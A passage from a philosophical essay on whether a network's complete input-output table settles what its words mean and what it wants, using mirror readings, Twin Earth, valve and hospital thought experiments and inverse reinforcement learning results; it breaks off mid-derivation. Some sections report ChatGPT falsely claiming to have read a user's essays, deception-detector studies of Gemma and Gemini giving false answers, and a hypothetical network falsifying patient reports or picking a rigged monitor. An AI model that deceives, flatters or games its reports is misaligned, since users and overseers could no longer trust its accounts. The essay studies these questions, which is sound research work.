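A implies B when B is true in every situation where A is true. If A implies B on the ordinary reading, every situation in [A] is also in [B], so every situation in [A]* is also in [B]*, and A still implies B on the mirror reading. Sentences that contradict each other still do, and sentences with the same meaning still have the same meaning as each other. "30 + 20 = 50" is true in every situation on the ordinary reading, so it is also true in every situation on the mirror reading. Because the mirror reading preserves all of these relations among the strings, no definition, translation or sum counts against it.

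The philosopher Jody Azzouni, in a related point about Putnam's argument, says that knowing which sentences in a set are true can do little by itself to determine what their words refer to. Adding more sentences rules out only readings that fail to preserve the relations among the sentences.

The mirror reading makes some of the network's sentences about our world false. Shops usually refund faulty goods when the receipt is genuine, but on the mirror reading, a sentence stating this means that they usually don't. This is a good reason to reject the reading, but it relies on knowing what shops do, and the table contains only the probability that the network assigns to the sentence. Truthful people in the mirror of our world, using the mirror language, would write exactly the same sentences as truthful people here.

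Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a similar argument with a language they call English*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. They argue that if the English and English* training texts had the same statistical properties, models trained on them would end up with the same internal weights and produce the same outputs. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, imagines two communities that live in different worlds and share no concepts, but use the same words with the same probabilities.

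Nissani argues that such a match must be possible, however unlikely, but doesn't show how it could hold across a large body of text. The mirror language is easier to accept because we can work out its sentences from English. But the world it describes is still peculiar, since if the mirror changes only payments and balances, honest customers in that world are delighted to receive nothing.

### Lewis on conventions

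In practice, nobody wonders whether "approve" means refusing to pay, because people don't use the word that way. The philosopher David Lewis developed an account of how use can settle what words mean. He treated a possible language as a pairing of strings with meanings, so English and the mirror language are two among infinitely many. On his account, a community speaks one of these languages if its members have a convention of trying to say what is true in it and believing what others say in it. Each member follows the convention because the others do and because everyone benefits from being understood.

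This excludes the mirror reading for a real shop, because its staff intend to pay when they write "approved", and customers who read the word expect money. Nobody uses the word with its mirror meaning. But this evidence is about what people do and expect, which isn't in the table. A mirror community could own a network with the same table, and there "approved" would mean that payment was refused.

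In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis also gave a more general objection to Putnam's argument. He held that some categories, such as cats, are better candidates for what a word means than gerrymandered ones such as cats*, whatever the speakers do. That would count against the mirror reading too, since on that reading "has £50" applies to a very artificial class of people. Like his constraints on assigning beliefs and desires, this is a rule for choosing among readings that fit the data equally well.

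### Whether a model's words have their ordinary meanings

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a convention among human beings doesn't cover the strings that a network produces. In their view, a sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions, which can be implicit. In one example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she mistakes a piece of sports equipment for the animal. Everyone else can see what it is. They think most people would judge her statement false, so what she meant by "bat" must help to determine what she said.

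They deny that language models have such intentions, partly because a model gets the same input code for "bat" whether the word means the animal or the equipment. On their view, users only pretend that a competent speaker wrote the output, although this pretence often leads users to true beliefs.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that meaning requires intention, even when people speak. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by a slip of the tongue. She has said something false and loses the point, although she never intended to use the word "rats". Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" for his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then carries out a test, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed his instructions.

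Stone and Stojnić also give a different account of how models handle ambiguity. "Racket" may start with the same code in every sentence, but later processing combines that code with information from the surrounding words. They cite evidence that models generally distinguish a word's senses this way. This weakens Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from the input code, although it doesn't show that a model intends anything.

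Stone and Stojnić hold that words keep their conventional meanings as long as the process that produces them has the right causal connection to earlier uses. The network has to act in accordance with the convention but need not take part in it. They compare the network to a chess program, whose outputs we can interpret as moves even though it isn't intentionally following the rules.

Sita's case and the slips of the tongue may conflict less than they seem to. Both senses of "bat" are English, so her case is about which English word she used. Even if her intention settles that, it doesn't follow that a model's "approve" could just as well mean "refuse to pay". Intention may only settle which meaning applies among those that English convention allows.

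In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine whether a model's words could inherit their meanings from its training text, as words on a photocopy inherit theirs from the original. The difficulty is that models produce sentences nobody has written before. Their answer starts with a simple program that replaces one name with another, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it has meaning because the name comes from meaningful text and the program preserves the grammar.

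They suggest that a language model similarly preserves what they call intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the string according to the conventions of the language. As a rough test, they imagine training the model on gibberish and conclude that its output would be gibberish too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use English* against this proposal. They argue that if the meanings of the training text could change while the outputs stayed the same, then the model responds to statistics rather than to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English* as from a page of English, and they agree that photocopies are meaningful. So a machine can pass meaning on even if it can't detect a change in meaning. The meaning of its output depends on which page was in the photocopier, or on which community wrote the model's training text.

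Lederman and Mahowald find a harder problem in new names. Asked to choose a historical figure and describe him under an invented name, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Reign of Terror and died during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no earlier use of it can explain why. They consider whether the intentions needed for the name to refer could come from the people who rated the model's answers in training, its creators, the person who wrote the prompt, or the reader, and find problems with each. For example, a random process could produce a prompt with no intention behind it. They think the problem would be easy to solve if the model itself had beliefs, desires and intentions.

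That solution is awkward for anyone who hopes to learn the model's desires from what its words mean, since the words would get some of their meaning from its desires. Stone and Stojnić offer an alternative. In their example, a friend plays the same game and intends to describe the politician Paul Barras, but gets the history wrong so that every detail fits Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić think the friend's text is about Robespierre. If they are right, the description can fix what the new name refers to without the friend or the model intending to refer to Robespierre.

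Wheeler's *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2025) gives the designers' intentions a larger role. A thermostat that displays 70.3°F can state a truth without intending anything, because its makers designed it to display the temperature. A bank's automatic message to "Samuel" refers to a particular customer even if no employee has him in mind. In Wheeler's view, a language model's outputs can likewise be true or false because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers. If an exact duplicate of the model arose by accident, without designers or human training text, its outputs would not state truths, even though it would have the same input-output table.

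Lederman and Mahowald imagine one team building a model to measure the probabilities of sentences and another building the same model as a chatbot. They object that it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meanings. This is a good objection to making meaning depend entirely on what the creators had in mind, but it doesn't rule out a role for training history, since both models could share a history of training on human text.

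There are several good reasons to read an actual English-language model's "approve" in the ordinary way, all of which depend on facts about the model's history or its users. The swapped reading is therefore a weak basis for practical worry. But the meaning of a sentence still doesn't settle what the network wants, because, as Stone and Stojnić say, a sentence can be meaningful without the chatbot itself meaning or asserting it.

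### Assertions, actions, predictions and lines of dialogue

In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word", and mentioned lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call this answer false only because it has its ordinary meaning. What the answer suggests about ChatGPT's goals depends on what kind of act it was.

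If it was an assertion, ChatGPT told Guinzburg something false, and perhaps wanted her to believe it. That would be a lie only if ChatGPT had some grasp of the truth. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks and colleagues, 2024) instead describes what language models produce as bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A complete table would help test this description, because it has rows in which Guinzburg pastes in the full text of an essay and rows in which she gives only a link. If the network claims equally often in both cases to have read the essay, its claim doesn't depend on whether it was given the text.

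The answer might instead have been a prediction of text. Initial training rewards a network for giving high probability to the words that come next, and a confident editor might well answer as ChatGPT did. A high probability for "I want to help you" need not show any wish to help, just as a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain need not want rain. Later training makes this comparison less exact, because developers also adjust the network to produce answers that people rate highly. The output then resembles an action chosen for its effect, such as pleasing the user.

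Some outputs are more obviously actions. For example, the shop's software might transfer money whenever the network produces "approve". In one environment for studying deception, a model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, can trade on it, and then has to report to its manager. The trade and the report are both text, and we call the trade an action and the report a statement because of what happens to the text afterwards.

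In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a case in which a one-letter answer could be either deception or refusal. The user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will allow them to build a biological weapon, and tells the model to reply only with a letter. A model that gives a wrong letter might be deceiving the user, or it might be refusing to help in the only way the instructions allow. Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. An agent trying to deceive would be unlikely to add this. A complete table would show how often each explanation follows the letter, but where the model gives only the letter, it could still be either deceiving or refusing.

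Smith and colleagues found the same uncertainty in MASK, a set of test prompts for measuring honesty. In one prompt, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, which contradicted the facts in the prompt. It also described its own rigid posture and racing pulse, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who had most likely written such prompts, it very often named AI safety or machine learning researchers. If the model was writing fiction, the false statement belongs to a character, and perhaps nobody was trying to deceive anyone. But Smith and colleagues note that asking a model about a prompt's realism may draw its attention to something it was not considering when it answered.

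### The network and its characters

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applies the idea of a character to everything that existing chatbots produce. Mallory accepts that their outputs are literally meaningless, but argues that they have meaning within a game of make-believe that users play. ELIZA's character was a therapist called DOCTOR. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew ELIZA was a program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Mallory thinks she was imagining that she had a therapist, much as a theatre audience imagines that a prop dagger is real, whereas Weizenbaum suspected delusion.

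Make-believe can also convey facts. Imagining Italy as a boot helps people find a town on the map, and a user can learn the capital of Burkina Faso from Siri. So the usefulness of a chatbot's answers doesn't show that they express its own beliefs. Mallory's theory explains less about what ELIZA wanted than about what DOCTOR wanted. DOCTOR wants to help the patient in the game, but there may be nothing that ELIZA wanted outside it.

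Modern chatbots can play many more characters than ELIZA could. Smith and colleagues describe the default character of most language models as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but a prompt can make a model play many others. The complete table has rows for all of them. If the refund network's instructions include "You are a corrupt clerk in a crime novel", it may approve the forged receipts and deny the genuine ones. This time the words keep their ordinary meanings and the rows really do differ, but it isn't clear whose goal they reveal.

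One way to find out might be to ask the network to stop pretending. Smith and colleagues followed the MASK prompts with "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?", and Gemini almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. But when its instructions said that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, they normally found it very hard to make Gemini give up that identity, although strong evidence against it could work. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think that telling Gemini it was Qwen may have changed what it believed about itself, in which case it was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

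The table would contain the result of every such follow-up, so it would show exactly how firmly the network keeps to each character. But "I am Gemini" is also an output, and one we would expect from the default assistant. An actor who stops playing Hamlet goes home and lives as someone else, whereas a network that stops playing a secret agent produces more text, usually in the assistant's voice. The table doesn't mark any row as the network speaking for itself.

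The wants might belong to the network as a whole. They would then have to explain both the honest clerk's decisions and the corrupt clerk's, and might be a single aim of producing whatever text suits the prompt. On this view, the corrupt clerk's decisions fulfill the network's aim, and neither clerk's attitude to fraud is the network's own.

Alternatively, each character might have its own wants for as long as the network plays it. The honest clerk would want to stop fraud, the corrupt clerk would want to profit from it, and the table would describe both. Someone would still have to decide when two conversations involve the same character. One could also give the assistant a special status, because developers trained the network to play it and it appears when the input doesn't ask for another character. The corrupt clerk would then be a performance by the assistant. But the assistant could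 be the default character without directing the others.

For an interpretationist, the answer depends on which wants best explain the behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald judge such explanations by whether they are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to use. Describing a model as a predictor of the next word may be accurate, but it is hard to use for working out how the model will solve a maths problem.

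These standards can favour different answers here. "The corrupt clerk wants a share of the money" makes it easy to predict the next reply in that conversation but doesn't help with other conversations. "The network produces text that suits the prompt" applies to far more rows but predicts less about each one. An interpretationist could accept both descriptions, or could say how much accuracy to give up for ease of use, but the table does not determine how much that should be.

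Developers have a practical reason to care whether the wants belong to the assistant or to the network. A villain's lines in a story are poor evidence of what the assistant wants, but if the wants belong to the network, those lines may show what it would do when a user, or a long and unusual conversation, draws it away from the assistant's role. Yet if the shop's software pays every claim the network approves, a forged claim costs the shop the same amount whether the approval came from the network, a character or nobody.

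## Thought experiments: the same network in a different environment

In the refund example, customers get their money because the shop's software turns the word "approve" into a bank transfer. If different software turned the same word into a cancelled order, the network's table would stay the same. A network's embedding is whatever connects its inputs and outputs to the world, including its sensors, tools, users and history. (Programmers also use "embedding" for the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a network, but that isn't the meaning here.) If a goal depends partly on the embedding, the table can't settle what the goal is, even when everyone agrees about what the output strings mean.

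### Vending machines and thermostats

Daniel Dennett illustrated this with an American soft-drink machine. Its coin detector goes into the same state for a US quarter and for a metal slug of the right size and weight, and it occasionally rejects a good quarter. We call accepting the slug and rejecting the quarter mistakes, although nothing in the detector's physics makes them mistakes. Dennett held that the detector detects quarters, rather than quarters and slugs, only because its designers, owners and users intend it to accept quarters.

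He then supposed that the machine goes to Panama. The quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 carry a different design, but American mints struck them from the same stock as US quarters, so the detector responds to both in the same way. In Panama the detector responds to every coin exactly as before, but now the machine is right to accept quarter-balboas, and a US quarter counts as a slug.

Dennett thought that what it means for the machine to accept its first Panamanian coin depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, accepting the first coin is correct, even if the new owner forgot to reset the counter of earlier coins. If the machine arrived by accident, accepting the first coin means nothing. That changes once someone notices that the machine is useful and starts using it.

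The vending machine is easy to move because it does so little. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, had already made a similar point about a thermostat. We might say that it wants the room to be warmer, but it has no concept of a room or of heat. Its control mechanism just produces one signal when some quantity is low and another when it is high. Engineers could therefore use the same mechanism for several jobs:

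| What the "low" signal indicates | What the output does | What the device regulates |
|---|---|---|
| The room is cold | Starts the boiler | Temperature |
| The tank is nearly empty | Opens the inlet | Amount of water |
| The train is slow | Opens the throttle | Speed |

Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat more connections. It gets an eye to recognise huddled, shivering people, an ear to hear them say how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Such a device would be no use for driving a train. Each addition reduces the number of environments in which it would work, until in practice only one interpretation is left, although Dennett thought others always remain possible in principle. He compared this to deciphering a code, an analogy he borrowed from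 the computer scientist John McCarthy. The more coded text we have, the less likely two unrelated decipherings are to both fit it.

These additions also change the table, since a thermostat with an eye has rows for images. Dennett is therefore comparing devices with different tables, which doesn't show that any one table fits only one environment. His comparison does suggest that a large language model's table fits far fewer environments than a thermostat's. If someone wired the refund network's decisions to a train's throttle and sent it reports from the train, the reports would make no sense as refund claims, and the network would probably respond to them differently than it does to claims. The rival interpretations most likely to still fit the table either reinterpret everything together, like the mirror reading of "approve", or differ about something that no input could reveal.

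### Wanting water

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, described Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is a different substance, XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, Oscar lives on Earth and an exact duplicate of him lives on Twin Earth, and nobody on either planet knows the chemistry that would distinguish the two liquids. Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O and his twin's to XYZ, because each uses the word for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff his own community calls "water".

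Putnam was writing about meaning, but the example extends to desire. When Oscar asks for water he wants H₂O, and when his twin asks for "water" he wants XYZ. If someone switched their glasses, both would drink happily without getting what they wanted. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes the corresponding difference in belief. He thinks that if this account is correct, an AI system's attitudes probably depend on its environment as well as its computations.

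It seems odd to tell a man who has just quenched his thirst that he didn't get what he wanted. We can explain this by distinguishing two kinds of content. A desire's wide content depends partly on the surroundings, while its narrow content depends only on the system itself. Oscar and his twin want different liquids in the wide sense. In the narrow sense they both want what Chalmers describes as "the clear liquid around here", and both got something that fits the description. We can think of narrow content as a rule that gives a wide content for each environment. The rule gives H₂O for Earth and XYZ for Twin Earth.

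Oscar's table would contain evidence about this rule. In some rows, a chemist tells him that the liquid in his glass is unlike anything in the local lakes. If he puts the glass down and says it isn't water, he probably wanted the local liquid rather than anything that looks like it. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) argues that what our words mean depends on outside facts partly because we are disposed to defer to experts who correct us. If we didn't defer, a different account of meaning would fit our language. The table records whether Oscar defers, but not which liquid is in the lakes.

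The table doesn't necessarily determine narrow content either, because narrow content can also depend on the mechanism. The coin-seeker and the end-seeker from the corridor example have the same table but store different targets, so their narrow contents might differ. Someone who knows only a network's table may therefore need to look both inside the network and at its surroundings.

Chalmers suggests that people who interpret AI systems could use facts about the environment when they have them, and descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" when they don't. He thinks they would lose little explanatory power. That seems right for water, because H₂O and XYZ serve the same purposes, but it is less clear when the same output has opposite results in two environments.

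### One network and two valves

Suppose that a language model receives reports of the water pressure in a pipe and answers each with one token, A or B. Engineers install copies of it in a greenhouse and a house, with the same prompt:

| Report | Output | Effect in the greenhouse | Effect in the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure low | A | Opens the valve | Closes the valve |
| Pressure high | B | Closes the valve | Opens the valve |

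Opening the greenhouse valve releases water from a reserve tank, which keeps the sprinklers running. The house valve is on the mains, and closing it limits the damage from a burst pipe, the usual cause of a sudden drop in pressure. Both engineers wired the valves correctly, and both devices work as intended.

We would naturally say that the greenhouse network wants to keep the pressure up and the house network wants to prevent a flood. Dennett treated the vending machine the same way when a new owner chose it for a new job. He also held that a thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because it is "fastened to the boiler". Chalmers describes theories on which an internal state represents whatever its resulting behaviour is directed at. Here, the same state causes the valve to open in the greenhouse and close in the house. The people who maintain the valves also need to describe them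 differently, because a valve that closes at low pressure needs repair in the greenhouse but not in the house.

One reason to think both networks want the same thing is that they are disposed to produce the same tokens in response to the same reports. On Robert Stalnaker's definition, a system's desires depend on how it is disposed to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that even an opponent of such accounts calls them the "standard theory" of desire. If a mechanic secretly swaps the pedals in a car, the driver will accelerate when she tries to brake, but she still wants to stop. Similarly, the wiring might change what the network brings about without changing what it wants.

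These two answers depend on different descriptions of the network's action. The two networks have the same dispositions if the action is producing the token A, but opposite ones if it is opening or closing a valve. We say the driver is trying to stop because we know she believes the left-hand pedal is the brake. To treat the network the same way, we would need to know what it believes A does.

Developers usually tell an AI agent what its tools do. If both prompts said that A opens the valve, the house network would have been misled, and the comparison with the driver would be fair. If each prompt described its own valve correctly, the networks would be using different rows of the table. A network that wanted to keep the pressure up would then respond to low pressure with A in the greenhouse and B in the house. In the original example the prompt doesn't mention valves, so the network may have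 no beliefs about them. In that case, the engineers' purposes seem to be the only reason to attribute different goals to the two networks.

Rows with longer inputs can also help. In the greenhouse, the pressure usually rises after the network produces A. In the house, the valve stays closed and the pressure stays low until a plumber repairs the pipe. A network that keeps answering A would work in both places. One that tried B after five consecutive low reports would reopen the valve and flood the cellar. It would seem to be trying to raise the pressure wherever someone installed it. The table therefore provides more evidence about a network that adjusts to results than about one that follows a fixed rule. To turn that evidence into a reward function, a researcher still has to assume what the outputs do, and later theorems show how much the result depends on that assumption.

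Even the network that tries B might be trying only to get reports of high pressure, rather than to raise the pressure itself.

### A healthy patient or good reports

The same question arises for a network that receives reports about a patient and replies with instructions. It might want the patient to be healthy, which is a goal about the world, or want reports that the patient is healthy, which is a goal about its own input. If the only way to improve the reports is to treat the patient, the two goals require the same instructions. But the complete table also has rows in which other options are available:

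| Situation that the input describes | If it wants a healthy patient | If it wants good reports |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is ill and a treatment is available | Treat | Treat |
| It can treat the patient or falsify all future reports | Treat | Falsify |
| It can choose an accurate monitor or one that always shows good health | Choose the accurate monitor | Choose the other monitor |

The table already contains the network's responses to these choices, so no hospital has to offer them. A network that wants good reports might refuse to falsify them because it expects an auditor to restore the true ones. But in other rows, the input includes an assurance that there is no auditor. For its outputs in all of these rows to match those of a network that wants a healthy patient, it would have to distrust every such assurance.

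So the table can distinguish wanting a healthy patient from simply wanting good reports, but not from every goal about the input stream. Suppose the network instead wants its whole history of inputs and outputs to indicate that the patient is healthy. It scores each complete history h by P(healthy | h), its own estimate of the probability that the patient is healthy given that history. The history includes the network's own outputs, so it also shows whether the network falsified the reports.

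When the network considers an action a, it can weight the score of each history that might follow by the probability of that history. If its probabilities are consistent, the expected score is

Σ P(h | a) × P(healthy | h) = P(healthy | a),

where the sum covers every history that could follow the action, and every probability takes account of the inputs so far. The right-hand side is the probability that the patient will be healthy if the network takes the action. A network that wanted a healthy patient would choose its actions by this same number, so the two goals require the same choice in every row.

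Suppose that treatment cures 70% of patients like this one and that 20% recover without it. A network that wants a healthy patient compares 0.7 with 0.2 and chooses treatment. A network that wants a history indicating good health also chooses treatment. If it treats the patient, it expects an accurate monitor to produce a history that scores 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.7. If it falsifies the reports instead, the history shows that it did so, and the good reports don't raise the score above 0.2.

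These two goals lead to the same outputs for every input and differ only in what counts as success. If the patient is ill but nothing in the history suggests it, a network that wanted a healthy patient has failed, while one that wanted a history indicating good health has succeeded. No input could reveal the difference, because any evidence of the illness would also lower the history's score. The same would be true in a simulated hospital that sent the same reports as a real one, since there would be no patient. (Some agents may have mistaken a real environment for a simulated one.) If engineers added a new sensor, the two networks might behave differently, depending on whether the scores took account of the new readings, but the table doesn't cover the modified system.

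Chalmers asks whether a pure language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, since it acts mainly by producing text and its initial goal is to predict words. He calls the question tricky, but thinks that such models can represent the structure of the world beyond language. The calculation above applies even to a model that does, because it could still care about either the world or its evidence about the world.

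### Whether training history matters

Some philosophers would look for the answer in how the system came to behave as it does. Ruth Millikan argued that the content of a mental state depends on its function, which usually means whatever natural selection favoured it for. Goldstein and Levinstein give Karen Neander's example of a perceptual state in toads that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with this state were better at catching flies, and Neander concludes that the state represents small, dark, moving objects.

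Goldstein and Levinstein think training can play the same role as natural selection. Training tends to keep weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection tends to keep traits that increase fitness. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts the weights toward lower error.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a version of this approach that applies directly to goals. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, it counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour in the past. Suppose that engineers trained one network in the greenhouse, rewarding it when the sprinklers kept running, and another in the house, rewarding it for limiting floods, and both ended up with the same table. On this account the networks have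 different success conditions, even in storage. If someone moved the greenhouse network to the house, closing the valve during a flood would not at first count as a success for it, although someone who looked only at its present wiring would say that it did.

Two training histories could lead to nearly the same table in practice, because developers often train one network to imitate another's outputs. Suppose the original hospital network learned from what happened to patients, and a perfect copy learned only from how closely its outputs matched the original's. Both would give the same instructions in every row. On Shea's account, the original would succeed when the patient is healthy, while the copy would apparently succeed when its output matches the original's.

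Different stages of training may also matter. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses a proposal by Coelho Mollo and Millière, who doubt that learning to predict missing words gives a model any function that concerns the world. They suggest that later training can, because it pushes the model's outputs to match the facts. If so, a network trained only to predict words might have goals about words, while a network with the same input-output table and the later training might have goals about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about word prediction, because an internal grasp of physics would help a model predict the text of a physics textbook. Training on word prediction could therefore favour weights that track the world.

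But history often leaves several answers open. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its eye may have wrongly signalled a fly or rightly signalled a dark moving spot. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) mentions the objection that behaviour and evolutionary history don't determine which of these a state represents. Dennett thought that when two accounts of a function are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is right. Training an agent on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end leaves the same ambiguity, because every reward follows both reaching the coin and reaching the end.

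A defender of history-based theories could reply that the developer's program rewarded the agent for touching the coin. But if the agent runs skilfully past the coin in every new level and stops at the right-hand end, the theory implies that it wants the coin and keeps failing to get it. This is a serious drawback for people who worry that networks will learn to pursue something other than what their developers rewarded, because the theory makes such a network seem incompetent rather than misdirected.

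Fred Dretske thought that a state gets its meaning during a learning period and keeps it afterwards. Jerry Fodor replied that any line between learning and later use is arbitrary, and asked whether a whistle blows when practice is over. The line is clearer for neural networks, since developers usually stop adjusting the weights before release. But developers may resume training later, and whether the network's goal changed would then have to depend on how much more training it had received.

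Dennett imagined someone who builds a robot to protect her while she hibernates until 2401. Over the centuries, the robot has to find energy, make plans that she never foresaw and form alliances with other robots, one of which might persuade it to abandon her. If the robot's goals are only borrowed from its maker, Dennett argued, ours are only borrowed from our genes, because natural selection built us to preserve them. Anyone who thinks that our desires are our own but the robot's aren't therefore has to explain why their origins make that difference. Dretske replied that an artefact could acquire meanings of its own through learning, but that before it had learned anything, it would have only the purposes that its makers gave it.

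Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person that comes into existence by chance, is a harder test for theories based on history. If his throat is dry, he reaches for a glass of water. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so a strict history-based theory implies that he doesn't want a drink. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports that Shea accepts that a newly created Swampman would not immediately have settled content. It adds that theories based solely on evolutionary history will be hard to apply to language models, which did not evolve, and asks whether learning, design or a state's role in the system could determine content instead.

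A faulty disk could fill up with random numbers that happen to match the weights of the trained hospital network. This chance network would have the same input-output table and the same mechanism as the trained one. The two would respond identically to new sensors, further training or edits to their activations, so the hospital could not find out which one it had installed by experimenting on the networks themselves. Yet a history-based theory could imply that the trained network wants the patient to be healthy and the chance network wants nothing.

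Swampman could acquire settled desires as he learns which actions quench his thirst. The chance network can't acquire them this way if its weights stay fixed. The hospital might keep using the network because patients recover, much as the franchise holder chose the vending machine, but that would give the network a purpose without changing anything inside it. As with the vending machine, it is doubtful whether this is enough for the network to want something.

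The two hospital networks also show how history differs from mechanism as evidence about a goal. The coin-seeker and the end-seeker have the same table, but looking inside them helps predict what they will do after an engineer extends their sensors. Learning that one hospital network came from training and the other from a faulty disk would not help predict what either will do in the same hospital. In practice, training records are useful because nobody can read a large network's goals directly from its weights. But the records are useful as evidence about the network as it is now, so someone who wants to know its goals in order to predict its behaviour has little reason to count its history as part of those goals.

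## Theorems: what the table fixes if the agent is assumed rational

Suppose everyone agrees on what a network's outputs mean and what they are connected to. Suppose also that the agent is rational, meaning it always does what best serves its goals given its beliefs. Then nobody has to decide which rows of the table are mistakes, as they did for the corridor agent, because a rational agent makes none by its own standard. Many different reward functions can still fit the same behaviour. Researchers have worked out fairly exactly which ones do, and how far observing the agent in other environments would narrow them down.

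### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and looks for reward functions that would make it optimal. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for the policy that earns the most reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the inverse problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which describes the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

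Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate this result for rewards that depend only on the agent's state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for each state, P_a gives the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action a, and P_π gives them when it follows the policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward once for each step the agent has to wait. The formula compares following the policy throughout with taking action a once and then returning to the policy. The policy is optimal if taking a different action first is never better. These conditions are linear inequalities in R, so the reward functions that satisfy them usually fill a whole region.

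That region always includes the reward function that gives zero everywhere. If an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, every policy is optimal for it. Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can rule out this reward function. A program that wins ten thousand games of chess might be indifferent to winning and just happen to play those moves. To reject this absurd explanation, we have to assume more than optimality, for example that an indifferent agent would move at random.

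Other alternatives are harder to dismiss. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that a change called potential shaping never affects which policy is optimal. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s' by action a with

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

For example, suppose a robot walks from home to an office, past a shop, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the office. Let Φ be 4 for the shop and 0 everywhere else, and let γ be 0.9. The robot now gets an extra 3.6 for entering the shop and loses 4 when it leaves. If it leaves on the next step, discounting reduces that loss to 3.6, so the two cancel. If it stays forever, it loses 0.4 on every step, and the discounted losses also add up to 3.6. Over any route, the discounted changes to the reward sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting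 state, which the robot can't change.

So a robot that only wants to reach the office behaves exactly like one that also enjoys arriving at the shop and dislikes being there afterwards. Similarly, a reward for finishing a correct proof could be split into smaller rewards for each step that brings the proof closer to completion, with matching penalties for steps that undo progress. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, without further knowledge of the environment, only shaping and changes such as doubling every reward are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

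### Observing the agent in several environments

Amin and Singh separate two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward function. One, representational ambiguity, concerns only how we write the rewards down. If four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent with either set of rewards would behave the same way in every environment with those states, so Amin and Singh treat them as the same incentives in different units.

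Experimental ambiguity arises when rival goals produce the same behavior in the observed environment, as when the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can choose any rules for how actions lead to new states needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward function as fully as theory allows. They make an exception for an agent with constant rewards, since it could imitate an agent with any goal.

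Their result rules out the robot's extra rewards for the shop, but only because they assume that the reward depends on the state alone. The extra rewards also depend on where the robot was before, because entering the shop gains 3.6 and remaining there loses 0.4. If goals can concern changes as well as states, rearranging the streets can't rule these rewards out, because the gains and losses cancel on every route through every layout. So even unlimited experiments identify the reward function only after someone has decided what kinds of things a goal can be about.

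### Using probabilities to measure preferences

An optimal policy shows which action is best but not by how much. A network's table contains probabilities, which could show more if the agent is softly optimal, meaning that it chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Formally, it maximises its total reward plus λ times the entropy (randomness) of its choices. A larger λ makes its choices more even.

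Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that fits such a policy. Choose any number v(s) for each state, to stand for how much total value the agent can expect from there, including the value it gets from randomness. There is then exactly one reward function f that makes both the policy and these values correct:

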